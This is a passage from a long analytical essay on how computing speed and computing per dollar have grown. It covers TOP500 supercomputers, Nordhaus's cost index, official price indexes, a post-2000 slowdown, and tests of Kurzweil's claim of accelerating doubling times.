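The largest known gap in the TOP500 list today is in China. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports that the country had several exascale-class machines it had not entered. TOP500 recorded a fall from 63 to 46 Chinese systems on the list in the first half of 2025, and Xinhua reported that only 18 remained by November 2026. LineShine was an exception, debuting on the list in first place.

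Some of the missing machines are publicly known. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois also declines to take part, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* notes that the systems used by the AI companies xAI and OpenAI are absent. Microsoft is an exception among the big cloud companies. Its Eagle system, built with H100 chips, ranked seventh in June 2026.

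Missing machines could change when the record speed passed particular milestones. If a Chinese computer reached one exaFLOP/s before Frontier, growth was faster up to that point and slower afterwards. But for the record to have doubled every year since 2013, someone would have to be hiding a machine 126 times as fast as LineShine at 64-bit arithmetic. At LineShine's efficiency, that machine would use more than five gigawatts, which rules it out.

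Linpack scores understate what AI machines can do. SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan ranked 21st on Linpack in June 2026, with 0.135 exaFLOP/s. It reached 3.3 exaFLOP/s, 24 times as much, on HPL-MxP, a version of the test that does much of the work with shorter numbers and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. LineShine's HPL-MxP score was less than four times its Linpack score, and it ranked fourth on HPL-MxP, behind El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier.

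Growth still falls short of an annual doubling when today's machines are credited with the speed they gain from using shorter numbers. From Tianhe-2's 64-bit score in 2013 to El Capitan's 16.7 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP in June 2026, the doubling time is 17 months, and part of that growth is a one-off gain from the shorter numbers. The very large AI clusters that companies now build need a separate record.

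### Ordinary computers of the same dates

The record machines pulled far ahead of the computers on people's desks. This comparison uses peak 64-bit speed throughout:

| Year | Desktop computer | Its peak | Record machine | Its peak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 66 MHz Pentium | 66 million | CM-5 | 131 billion | 2,000 |
| 2008 | quad-core, 3 GHz | 48 billion | Roadrunner | 1.38 × 10^15 | 29,000 |
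| 2024 | 16-core Ryzen 9 9950X | 2.2 × 10^12 | El Capitan | 2.8 × 10^18 | 1.3 million |

The gap was even smaller in the late 1970s. The Cray-1 could do up to 160 million floating-point operations per second and the VAX-11/780 about one million instructions per second, a ratio of very roughly 160.

Desktop processors doubled in speed about every 19 months between 1993 and 2008 and about every 35 months between 2008 and 2024, both slower than an annual doubling. Supercomputer builders could add thousands of processors as well as wait for better ones, while a desktop usually has just one. Record speeds take a long time to reach the desktop. The Ryzen's peak is only slightly higher than the 1.83 teraFLOP/s of ASCI Red, a supercomputer from 26 years earlier.

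Graphics cards narrow the gap for programs that can use them. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) gives the example of AMD's RX 7600, a $270 card with a peak speed of 21.4 teraFLOP/s. That is 16 times ASCI Red's Linpack speed, but it applies only to 32-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, the card runs at a few percent of its 32-bit rate.

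## How much more computing does a dollar buy than in 1940?

By 2014, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought roughly 160 trillion times as much computing as in 1940, which works out to a doubling every 19 months. That figure comes from a data series by Muehlhauser and Rieber, which AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares with several others. If computing per dollar had doubled every year, the gain would have been about 120 million times larger.

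Most long-run estimates of this kind go back to a few shared lists of old machines. Nordhaus explains his methods in the most detail.

### One scale for clerks and computers

Before the Second World War, nearly all commercial calculating machines could only add. To score them on the mix of seven additions to one multiplication described earlier, Nordhaus assumed that their operators multiplied by repeated addition. For manual work, he used a 1909 test by the Burroughs company, in which a clerk needed nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. Nordhaus also timed some sums himself.

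The speed of the abacus was harder to estimate because it depends heavily on the user's skill. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, against 120 for the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. That would make the abacus about four and a half times as fast as pencil and paper. But the Japanese licensing exams of the 1950s suggest that someone with the lowest grade of licence was only about 10 percent faster than a person with a pencil.

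Arithmetic speed alone is a poor measure of an electronic computer's performance, because the computer also has to store data and move it in and out. For machines from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus relied largely on a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation that includes memory size and input-output time. Knight based the formula's weights on the instructions used in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs on IBM computers. For later machines, Nordhaus used test programs, first Dhrystone, a short program written in 1984, and then the suites of the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), whose tasks include compressing files, playing chess and simulating crashes. Ratings relative to a reference machine, such as the VAX-11/780, link the results of one test to those of the next.

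Small errors at each join in the chained index could add up over a gain of several hundred billionfold. To check the index, Nordhaus had a colleague time arithmetic on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer, which did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. By Moravec's formula, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil. By the chained index, it was 410 billion times as powerful. The difference is about 15 percent, or a fifth of one doubling.

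This is reassuring about the joins, but it only tests addition and multiplication. Results from modern test programs differ by more than that. For 30 computers sold in 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar improved by 38 percent a year on one set of office tasks and 24 percent on another, and Nordhaus could not find out why. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar doubled every 13 months on his own index and every 16 months on WorldBench, a set of tests for personal computers. People who mainly wrote letters and kept spreadsheets probably gained somewhat less than his figures imply.

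The index is also biased in the other direction. A 1950 computer could not have run a modern chess program or web browser at any price, so an index based on today's tasks would show an even larger gain. Nordhaus thinks this second bias outweighs the first, and that the true cost of computing has fallen faster than his index shows.

### What an operation costs

Nordhaus treats a computer as something its owner rents by the second. In the 2007 article the yearly rent is 20 percent of the purchase price, made up of 10 percent for interest and 10 percent for depreciation, and he adds operating costs. He assumes 2,000 hours of use a year, which is 7.2 million seconds:

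cost of a million operations = (yearly rent + yearly operating cost) / (7.2 million × speed in millions of operations per second)

A Dell OptiPlex desktop cost $809 in late 2005, which makes its rent $162 a year, or about 0.002 cents per second of use. Dividing that by the machine's speed gives the capital cost of an operation. The only cost of manual calculation is wages. A million computations on Nordhaus's scale would take a clerk 278 hours and cost $458 in 2006 prices, which implies a wage of $1.65 an hour.

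The assumption of 2,000 hours a year suits an office computer, but a machine in a data centre may run all year. Running for 8,760 hours would cut the capital cost of each operation by a factor of 4.4, or about two doublings. This matters for the price of computing today but has very little effect on an average over 60 years.

This pricing method probably explains a discrepancy that AI Impacts noticed in the 2001 draft. Its survey says the cost scale on Nordhaus's main chart differs from other sources by around seven orders of magnitude and appears to be mislabelled. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* repeats the warning and adds that the group had not had time to investigate.

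In the draft, a typical computer of 2001 cost $1,730 and ran at 3,100 MIPS, or 56 cents per MIPS. Nordhaus lists a cost of $0.000000043 for the same class of machine, which is 13 million times lower. This gap is about what one would expect if the first figure is the price of owning a MIPS and the second is the price of using it for one second. The chart's label, "cost per MIPS-E", could mean either. If this explanation is right, the data contain no error of seven orders of magnitude, and the growth rates are unaffected because Nordhaus converts purchase prices into rents the same way for every year.

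The fastest computers could once deliver more computing per dollar than small ones, but by the early 2000s they had lost this advantage. In the appendix to the 2002 draft, Nordhaus lists the CDC 6600, the record machine of 1964, at $7.5 million, and the PDP-8, a minicomputer of 1965, at $21,000. The CDC cost about 360 times as much but scored nearly 1,200 times as high, on an index that rises with memory and number length as well as speed. IBM's $50 million Blue Horizon supercomputer, by contrast, cost about 34 times as much per calculation as a Dell personal computer of 2004.

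### The gain since manual calculation, and since 1940

In his abstract, Nordhaus estimates the total gain since manual calculation at 1.7 trillion-fold to 76 trillion-fold, depending on the measure. The body of the article gives slightly different figures for 1850 to 2006. Speed rose about two-trillion-fold, as described earlier, while computing per inflation-adjusted dollar rose 7.1 trillion-fold and computing per hour's wages rose 73 trillion-fold. The wage figure is about ten times the dollar figure because real wages rose about tenfold.

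Almost none of the fall in the cost of computing happened before the war. In Nordhaus's regression, the cost fell by 0.6 percent a year before 1945, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. A statistical test dates the start of the faster decline to 1944, though it can't distinguish that year from those around it. A million computations cost $92 in 2006 prices on the typical device of 1900 to 1939 and about $0.00000000014 on the typical computer of 2000 to 2006, so a dollar bought about 670 billion times as much computing.

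The three versions of the study report different growth rates for the period since the break:

| Version | Devices | Growth as published | Ordinary growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 draft | 107 | 55% from 1940 | 55% | 19.0 months |
| 2002 draft | 187 | close to 50% from 1940 | about 50% | 20.5 months |
| 2007 article | 253 | 45% from 1945 | 57% | 18.5 months |

Nordhaus's published percentages fall with each new estimate, but the 2007 figure is a logarithmic rate and the other two are ordinary annual rates. When converted to an ordinary annual rate, the 2007 figure is the highest of the three.

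The choice of a machine to represent 1940 has a modest effect on the doubling time of computing per dollar. In the 2002 appendix, a fixed amount of computing cost $19,200 on the Bell Labs relay calculator of 1939 and $1,360 on Zuse's Z3 of 1941, both in 1996 prices. Despite this fourteenfold difference, the doubling time up to the typical computer of 2000 is 19 months measured from the Bell Labs machine and 21 months measured from the Z3.

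Growth was far from steady after the break. These are the 2007 article's rates for computing per dollar, by decade:

| Period | Logarithmic rate per year | Ordinary growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 57% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 53% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 44% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 24% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 110% | 11 months |
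| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 84% | 14 months |

The decade from 1985 to 1995 was the only one in which the computing that a dollar buys doubled in less than a year. The rates for single decades are less certain than the average. All three versions of Nordhaus's paper show a slow period between 1960 and 1985, but they differ on when it occurred. The 2001 draft has the slowest growth in the 1960s, with a doubling time of 44 months. In the 2002 draft, the 1960s and 1970s are almost equally slow, with doubling times of 31 and 33 months. Nordhaus wrote in 2007 that he had been unable to settle either the timing or the cause of the slowdown.

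### Other estimates

AI Impacts compared four long-run sources on the price of computing. Two are Nordhaus's 2001 draft and the series by Muehlhauser and Rieber. The third is work by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who needed a hardware forecast for their 2008 roadmap on simulating a human brain and fitted trends to John McCallum's list of processor speeds and prices. The fourth is a Wikipedia table of what a billion floating-point operations per second cost at various dates.

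| Estimate | Unit per dollar | Time for a tenfold gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 1940–2001 | standard operations | 5.3 years | 19 months |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 1940–2014 | MIPS | 5.2 years | 19 months |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, from the 1940s | MIPS | 5.6 years | 20 months |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, from the 1940s | FLOP/s | 7.7 years | 28 months |
| Wikipedia, 1961–2015 | FLOP/s | 3.9 years | 14 months |

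The Wikipedia estimate deserves little weight. It has only two entries from before 1990, and AI Impacts tried for half an hour to confirm the newest entry but could not.

The first three rows agree closely, but they are not independent. Nordhaus's 2001 draft took much of its data from Moravec and some from Kurzweil, so it can't independently confirm Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a series that also rests largely on Moravec. McCallum's list seems to be separate and is the best evidence that the others are roughly right. Nordhaus used that list for the newer machines in his 2002 and 2007 versions, so those versions aren't a separate check either.

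Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a tenfold gain takes 5.6 years for MIPS per dollar (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9) and 7.7 years for FLOP/s per dollar (6.5 to 9.2). The difference is larger than chance would explain, and over 60 years it amounts to a factor of about 800 in the total gain.

Part of the reason is that FLOP/s rose more slowly than MIPS. Sandberg and Bostrom found that a computer's FLOP/s grew as its MIPS to the power of 0.89, so a machine with ten times the MIPS had only about 7.8 times the FLOP/s. This alone would lengthen 5.6 years to 6.3, a third of the way to 7.7. The rest of the difference may arise because the set of machines with MIPS scores differs from the set with FLOP/s scores.

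Memory is the likeliest explanation for why FLOP/s lagged. The FLOP/s figures come from Linpack, which has to fetch large amounts of data, while a short test like Dhrystone mainly tests the processor. If the processor gets faster but the memory doesn't, a computer's MIPS rating will improve more than its Linpack score. The better unit depends on the use, since FLOP/s per dollar is closer to what a scientist needs and MIPS per dollar is closer to what a business running ordinary software needs.

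### Why official price indexes fall more slowly

Governments track computer prices too, because they need to separate inflation from real growth in output. Until December 1985 the US national accounts used the price of the box, with no allowance for better machines. The official indexes have since adjusted for quality, but they still show much slower progress than Nordhaus does. His 2007 article compares them, with all declines measured relative to general inflation and given as logarithmic rates:

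| Index | Period | Decline per year | Price halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, computers and peripherals | 1969–2004 | 18.7% | 44 months |
| Official, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 28.6% | 29 months |
| Official, workstations and personal computers (producer prices) | 1993–2004 | 31.2% | 27 months |
| Official, semiconductors (producer prices) | 1990–2004 | 50.5% | 16 months |
| Berndt and Rappaport, personal computers | 1989–1999 | 38.3% | 22 months |
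| Chwelos, desktop computers | 1990–1998 | 37.2% | 22 months |
| Nordhaus, computing power | 1969–2005 | 50.7% | 16 months |
| Nordhaus, computing power | 1990–2002 | 57.5% | 14 months |

Berndt and Rappaport, and Chwelos, are academic economists who built their own indexes. Over 35 years, a price decline of 18.7 percent a year makes computers about 700 times cheaper, while a decline of 50.7 percent a year makes computing about 50 million times cheaper.

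Nordhaus has two main explanations. The first is that official statisticians price a computer's features rather than its performance. They have mostly used the "hedonic" method, which estimates the value of each feature from market prices and then calculates how the price of a fixed bundle of features changes. A US formula from 1999 included clock speed, memory, disk size, and whether the machine came with speakers, but no test of how fast it ran programs. Such a formula usually values each feature separately and adds up the values, although a computer with a fast processor is still slow if it has too little memory.

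The results can also be unstable. In a study by Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport that Nordhaus cites, the estimated value of speed changed more than tenfold from one year to another. Their estimates of the yearly fall in desktop prices from 1989 to 1992 ranged from 9.7 to 36.6 percent, depending on how they set up the equation.

The second explanation, which Nordhaus considers more important, is that a computer contains much more than a processor. The processor in the $809 Dell cost $218, and the rest of the price paid for disks, ports, software, assembly and a case. An official index averages the price changes of all these parts. If processing accounts for a quarter of the price and gets 50 percent cheaper each year, while everything else gets 10 percent cheaper, the average decline is 20 percent. Nordhaus treats the whole $809 as the price of computing. Counting only the computing part would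 raise his estimate of the price decline since 1965 from 45 to 48 percent a year.

The table supports the second explanation. The official index for semiconductors, which leaves out the case and the disk drive, fell nearly as fast as Nordhaus's cost of computing. Chwelos used performance tests but found a decline of only 37 percent, because he was pricing a whole desktop with all the features that buyers wanted. The official indexes measure the price of computers, so Nordhaus's index is the better guide to the price of a calculation.

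Some of the apparent gap arises because some figures report the fall in price and others report the rise in computing per dollar. When a price falls by 50 percent, a dollar buys 100 percent more. In the 2002 draft, Nordhaus equates a 41 percent yearly fall in the cost of computation, before adjusting for inflation, with a 73 percent yearly rise in real performance per dollar.

### Did progress slow down after 2000?

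Nordhaus's data end in 2006. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the approach to 2022 by matching processors' SPEC scores with their release prices from hardware websites. Their series covers processors, mostly for servers, rather than whole computers, so it isn't a direct continuation of his.

SPEC publishes "speed" scores, which measure how quickly a machine finishes one task, and "rate" scores, which measure how many tasks it completes in a given time when it can work on several at once. The two improved together until about 2005. Growth in speed scores then slowed, while rate scores kept improving at their old pace until around 2015, because chip makers were adding processor cores instead of making each core much faster. Someone with one long calculation that can't be divided therefore saw progress slow a decade earlier than someone running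 a busy web server. Processor performance has risen about a hundredfold since 2000, doubling every three and a half years. Its growth was slower than Moore's law in every period the study covers.

The two economists are more optimistic about cost. They conclude that computation kept getting cheaper rapidly, especially when graphics chips and rented cloud computers are counted, and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s.

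This matters because official figures suggest an earlier and sharper change. Coyle and Hampton describe work by Byrne and colleagues, who measured the chip industry's output by counting transistors. The resulting index shows a smaller boom in the 1990s and a smaller slowdown from the late 2000s than the official statistics do, so the official statistics probably exaggerated both. Byrne has also estimated that about 80 percent of US production of electronic equipment is measured with price indexes whose quality adjustments are based on little or no research.

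A real slowdown is still likely. Coyle and Hampton cite several authors, including the economist Kenneth Flamm, who argue that Moore's law itself is slowing as chips approach physical limits. The AI Impacts survey also suggests a slowdown. From 2011 to 2017, 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar for the cheapest hardware grew at a rate that would increase it tenfold every 10 to 16 years, doubling it every three to nearly five years. That measure excludes any gains AI chips made by using numbers with fewer bits.

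The date of the slowdown is less certain than its existence. The working paper puts it in the mid-2010s, but its regression allows the trend to change only in 2005 and 2015, which the authors chose in advance. A change in 2010 would have appeared partly at each date. Hampton's (2023) summary of the results mentions a slight slowdown around 2010, and the journal version of the paper, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), also dates it from 2010.

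## Has the doubling time itself been getting shorter?

The doubling time of computing per dollar fell over the twentieth century, from three or four years by the usual estimates to little more than one, but it has not kept shrinking since. Ray Kurzweil, whose chart made the idea of ever-faster doubling famous, now describes the trend as a straight line, which means a constant doubling time.

### Three years, two years, one year

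Kurzweil made an early version of the claim in *The Intelligent Universe*, published by Edge. He wrote that price-performance took three years to double at the beginning of the twentieth century, two years in the middle, and less than one year at the time of writing. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, repeats the first two figures but puts the third at one year.

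Other people saw the same pattern. On Moravec's chart, the computing that $1,000 buys doubles every four years from 1900 to 1940, every two years until 1980 and every year after that. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for information technology, also says that a century of progress seems to be accelerating. But Moravec's chart and Kurzweil's are not independent, because the notes to Kurzweil's chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, list Moravec's data among the sources.

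The figure for 1900 is the weakest of the three, because Nordhaus found that the cost of computing barely fell before the trend changed around 1945. The figure for 2000 is close to his estimates for 1985 to 2006.

### The feedback argument and its equations

Kurzweil's explanation, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, is that better computers help people design still better ones. The appendix turns this into equations with two main quantities. V is calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

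V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1 × c2 × W. Knowledge therefore grows by a constant percentage, and the solution is

W = W0 × e^(c1 c2 t)

This is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time of ln 2 / (c1 c2). The acceleration comes from a further assumption. As computers become better value, people spend more on them, so Kurzweil adds a quantity N for the resources devoted to computing and lets it grow exponentially too:

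N = c3 × e^(c4 t)

dW/dt = c2 × N × V = c1 c2 c3 × e^(c4 t) × W

The percentage growth rate of W is now c1 c2 c3 × e^(c4 t), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential, with one exponential inside another:

W = W0 × exp[(c1 c2 c3 / c4) × e^(c4 t)]

The doubling time shrinks by a fixed percentage each year but never reaches zero. Kurzweil fitted a curve of this shape to twentieth-century machines. With S as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, it is

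S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table compares this formula with growth that stays at its rate of 2000.

| Year | S from the formula | Doubling time in the formula | S if growth stays at the 2000 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 49 months | – |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 27 months | – |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months | 2.5 × 10^9 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months | 4.3 × 10^21 |

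The two curves differ by a factor of eight after 23 years and by more than 30,000 after 49. Kurzweil used the formula to forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2023 and that of the whole human race in about 2049. He estimates one brain's computing power at 10^16 calculations per second. The formula gives slower growth than he claimed in words. Its doubling time falls to three years in about 1925, two years in 1959 and one year only in 2015.

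The equations also fit the data less well than they seem to. In the fitted curve, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, or 1.2 percent a year. The equations make the growth rate proportional to N, the resources devoted to computing, so N would also have to grow by 1.2 percent a year. Kurzweil put those resources at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would mean nearly $300 billion a year in 1905. That is an impossible sum for an industry that made adding machines and punched-card equipment, so spending must have grown far faster. If the growth rate had been proportional to spending, the curve would bend upwards much more sharply than it does. Something else, perhaps the increasing difficulty of each improvement, must have offset most of the effect of the extra spending.

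Small changes to the equations also produce very different forecasts. If dW/dt is proportional to W² instead of W, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil rejects this case because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy. He prefers to add a term W × ln W, based on the idea that a network of n users is worth about n × log n. This again gives a double exponential. He points out that the result matches the shape he had already seen in the data, so it isn't separate evidence for that shape.

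### How the curve became a straight line

*The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, has a new chart of the best price-performance achieved by each date from 1939 to 2023, in calculations per second per 2023 dollar. He calls the trend a "roughly straight line" in the book, but he called it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" in a 2024 Science Friday interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*.

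Part of the change comes from the starting date. The 2005 chart began in 1900 with mechanical calculators. The new one covers only the era of programmable computers, to make the machines easier to compare, so it omits the slow early decades that caused much of the old chart's curve. The end date has also changed. The version Kurzweil discussed on the Lex Fridman Podcast stopped in 2021. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking 20 years since Kurzweil's forecast, the 2024 book lists machines from Zuse's Z2, which Kurzweil dates to 1939, to Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip from 2023.

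Kurzweil gives different figures for the total gain. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of the book, gives a 20 quadrillion-fold gain in 80 years. On Science Friday he said 75 quadrillion-fold, but the endpoints he gave, 0.000007 and 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, differ by a factor of only 19 quadrillion. The smaller figure therefore matches the chart in the book. A 75 quadrillion-fold gain from the same start would require about 525 billion calculations per second per dollar. In his 2025 talk, Kurzweil named an Nvidia chip as the endpoint, so the larger figure is probably based on a newer chip than the one in the book.

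The choice between them hardly affects the doubling time:

| Gain | Period | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 quadrillion-fold | 84 years | 54.1 | 18.6 months |
| 75 quadrillion-fold | 85 years | 56.1 | 18.2 months |

Both results are close to 18 months, but Kurzweil said on Science Friday that the cloud gets twice as fast every year for the same money.

Kurzweil's later book allows a better test of acceleration. It says that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, when *The Singularity Is Near* came out. That is 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months, which is also the current doubling time given in the book. The remaining 40.6 doublings took place over the 66 years before 2005, or one every 19.5 months. The newer data therefore still show some acceleration, but much less than he predicted. His 2005 formula gives a 220,000-fold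 gain from 2005 to 2023, about 20 times the gain he reports.

By 2023, the formula's prediction was about 80 times too high. *Halfway to the Singularity* makes the same comparison, puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude, and notes that Kurzweil avoids numerical forecasts of price-performance in the sequel. The essay's forecast is that $1,000 will buy 10^15 or 10^16 calculations per second in 2045, and 10^19 at most. Kurzweil's original forecast for that decade was 10^26.

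Even the mild acceleration may come from a switch to shorter number formats. The TPU v5e does 393 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so Kurzweil's figure of 135 billion per dollar implies a price of about $2,900. At the slower 16-bit rate, the chip would have to cost about half that. His figure therefore probably counts 8-bit operations, while the best machines of 2005 worked with longer numbers. If shorter numbers account for a factor of four, the remaining growth since 2005 has a doubling time of 19 months, almost the same as before.

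### Why the choice of machines matters

Kurzweil plots only the machines that set a new record for price-performance, so a historian doesn't need data on every computer ever sold. This also makes the trend look smoother. The plot omits the many machines that offered worse value, and because a record can never fall, a poor decade appears as a gap between dots.

Records are also sensitive to errors. Underestimating a machine's price may wrongly put it on the chart, while overestimating the price removes it unnoticed, so the errors that remain tend to exaggerate performance per dollar. The type of product can also change. The Z2 was a complete computer, while a TPU is a chip that needs a host computer, memory and a network.

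The investor Steve Jurvetson has updated Kurzweil's chart several times, using the same rule. He says thousands of points he doesn't plot lie below his line, including everything Intel has made in the past 15 years. The record has passed from Intel's processors to Nvidia's graphics chips and then to chips designed for AI. One version of the chart shows a 10^19-fold gain over about 125 years, or a doubling every 24 months. A later version shows a 10^21-fold gain over 128 years, or a doubling every 22 months.

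The two versions are only three years apart, but the total gain rose a hundredfold between them. Rounding to whole powers of ten could explain some of this. The last dot on the later chart is also a prediction, for a 2026 chip from Mythic, a company Jurvetson has invested in. In his caption for the earlier version, he describes a double exponential and says that the computing $1,000 could buy had doubled every year for 35 years. Kurzweil's newer data contradict this, since annual doubling from 2005 to 2023 would have produced a 262,000-fold gain, 23 times what he found.

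The older charts are difficult to check. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber report that they could not find the data behind the 2012 version of Kurzweil's chart or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation. They also describe his dispute with the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, who denied that computing had grown exponentially in the strict sense of a constant percentage rate. Kurzweil replied by comparing a quarter-MIPS machine costing several million dollars, which he had used at MIT in 1967, with a 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000. Computing power per dollar rose several millionfold between the two, but two machines can't show whether growth was steady, and Tuomi had never claimed that progress was linear.

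### A statistical test

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested whether the doubling time had changed. They used figures that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had collected on data storage, data transmission and calculation. Each of the three has one series for performance and one for performance per dollar, and five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The calculation data run from mechanical calculators to supercomputers and, like Kurzweil's chart, include only record-setting machines.

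The team compared four kinds of growth:

| Model | What happens to the doubling time | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | stays constant | 4 |
| Two-piece exponential | changes once, at a date chosen to fit the data | 6 |
| Double exponential | shrinks, but never reaches zero | 5 |
| Hyperbola | shrinks by the same amount each year and reaches zero at a definite date | 5 |

The main test used a formula that contains both the exponential and the hyperbola:

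y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, growth is faster than exponential, and the doubling time shortens by 0.693 × |λ| years every year. The model also allows neighbouring records to have similar errors. Otherwise, a run of unusually good machines in one decade would count as many separate pieces of evidence for a bend.

λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so the team rejected a constant doubling time. The two-piece exponential also did better than the simple one in a separate test on every series.

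Choosing among the three alternatives was much harder. Nagy and colleagues scored each model on how well it fitted, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series. The double exponential, Kurzweil's preferred curve, scored worse than the hyperbola in four and came third overall. But they call the comparison a very close race, and the differences were too small to establish which model fits best.

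This result supports Kurzweil less than it appears to. A two-piece exponential needs only one change in the growth rate, such as Nordhaus's break around the Second World War, and the doubling time can be constant before and after it. The test therefore rejects a single constant rate since the nineteenth century, but it doesn't show that the doubling time kept shrinking after 1940. The team did not interpret its own breakpoints as technological revolutions, and it quoted Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". It also expected the two-piece model to forecast badly, since a trend that has changed once could change again.

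The data came from a 2006 article, so they end before most of the slowdown described earlier, and the team warned that a curve fitted to past records may not predict new ones. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, argue that a hyperbola is a sign that a trend will break, because performance cannot become infinite. Their example is a hyperbola fitted to the world's population in a 1960 paper, which reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed long before that date.

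Two other series do show shorter doubling times near the end of the century. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's calculation data to 2014, and AI Impacts found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold about every four years from 2000 onwards. That is a doubling every 14 months, compared with 20 months from 1940 to 2000. But that rate is no faster than Nordhaus's for 1985 to 1995, so the doubling time had probably stopped shrinking by then.

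The second series measures installed capacity. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites estimates by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. The doubling time fell from 16 months to 13 and then to 12. Installed capacity rises when people buy more machines as well as when the machines improve, so these figures fit Kurzweil's point about growing resources but are not evidence that the computing power a dollar buys was growing ever faster.

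Researchers have mostly continued to use constant rates. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) models the performance of each technology as Q = Q0 × e^(k(t − t0)), with a fixed k, and cites a long list of studies in support. It also uses only record-breaking products, so using only records doesn't by itself lead researchers to a double exponential.

### A thousandfold gain by 2030?

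*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, used Kurzweil's older curve to forecast the rest of the decade. Recent studies had found that price-performance doubled every two to three years. The post argued that these studies were too narrow because they covered only graphics chips. Each type of hardware improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, but a new type has always taken over in time to keep the long-run trend going.

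The author's curve had a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 and pointed to a gain of roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about tenfold for ordinary exponential growth. The 1,000-fold gain doesn't fit well with that doubling time. Seven years at 0.93 years per doubling gives 7.5 doublings, or a 184-fold gain, which rises to about 230-fold if the doubling time keeps shrinking as in Kurzweil's formula. A 1,000-fold gain would need a doubling every 8.4 months. The author described the 1,000 as approximate and guessed that the gain would be at least a hundredfold.

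When a reader asked how the curve would have performed on past data, the author replied that it was an "eyeballed" fit to Kurzweil's own curve, so it adds no independent evidence. Kurzweil's formula gives almost the same doubling time for 2023, 0.91 years. The newest machine in the post, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, does 7.9 × 10^13 calculations per second per $1,000. The formula gives that level for 2016 and a level 135 times higher for 2023. A gap that large is easy to miss on a logarithmic chart covering more than a century, and the author considered the card essentially on trend.

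Readers also objected to the number formats. The post's table of 2023 hardware labels the RX 7600 and Nvidia's RTX 4090 as 8-bit but lists their speeds for longer numbers, and its figures for the H100 assume sparse data. A commenter pointed out that the RTX 4090 has special circuits for multiplying matrices that do 661 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, eight times the speed in the table. Using that speed would bring the best hardware of 2023 to within a factor of 26 of Kurzweil's formula, but it would mean comparing 8-bit operations with earlier machines' calculations on longer numbers.

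Another objection was that transistors are approaching physical limits. The author answered that price-performance can improve without faster chips if manufacturing gets cheaper or prices fall. A reader added that Nvidia reportedly kept 80 to 90 percent of the H100's price as profit, leaving room for a large price cut. But a reader who looked up company accounts found that AMD, which makes the RX 7600, had an operating income of only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion in 2023. Even a tenfold price cut would be a one-time gain of only 3.3 doublings.

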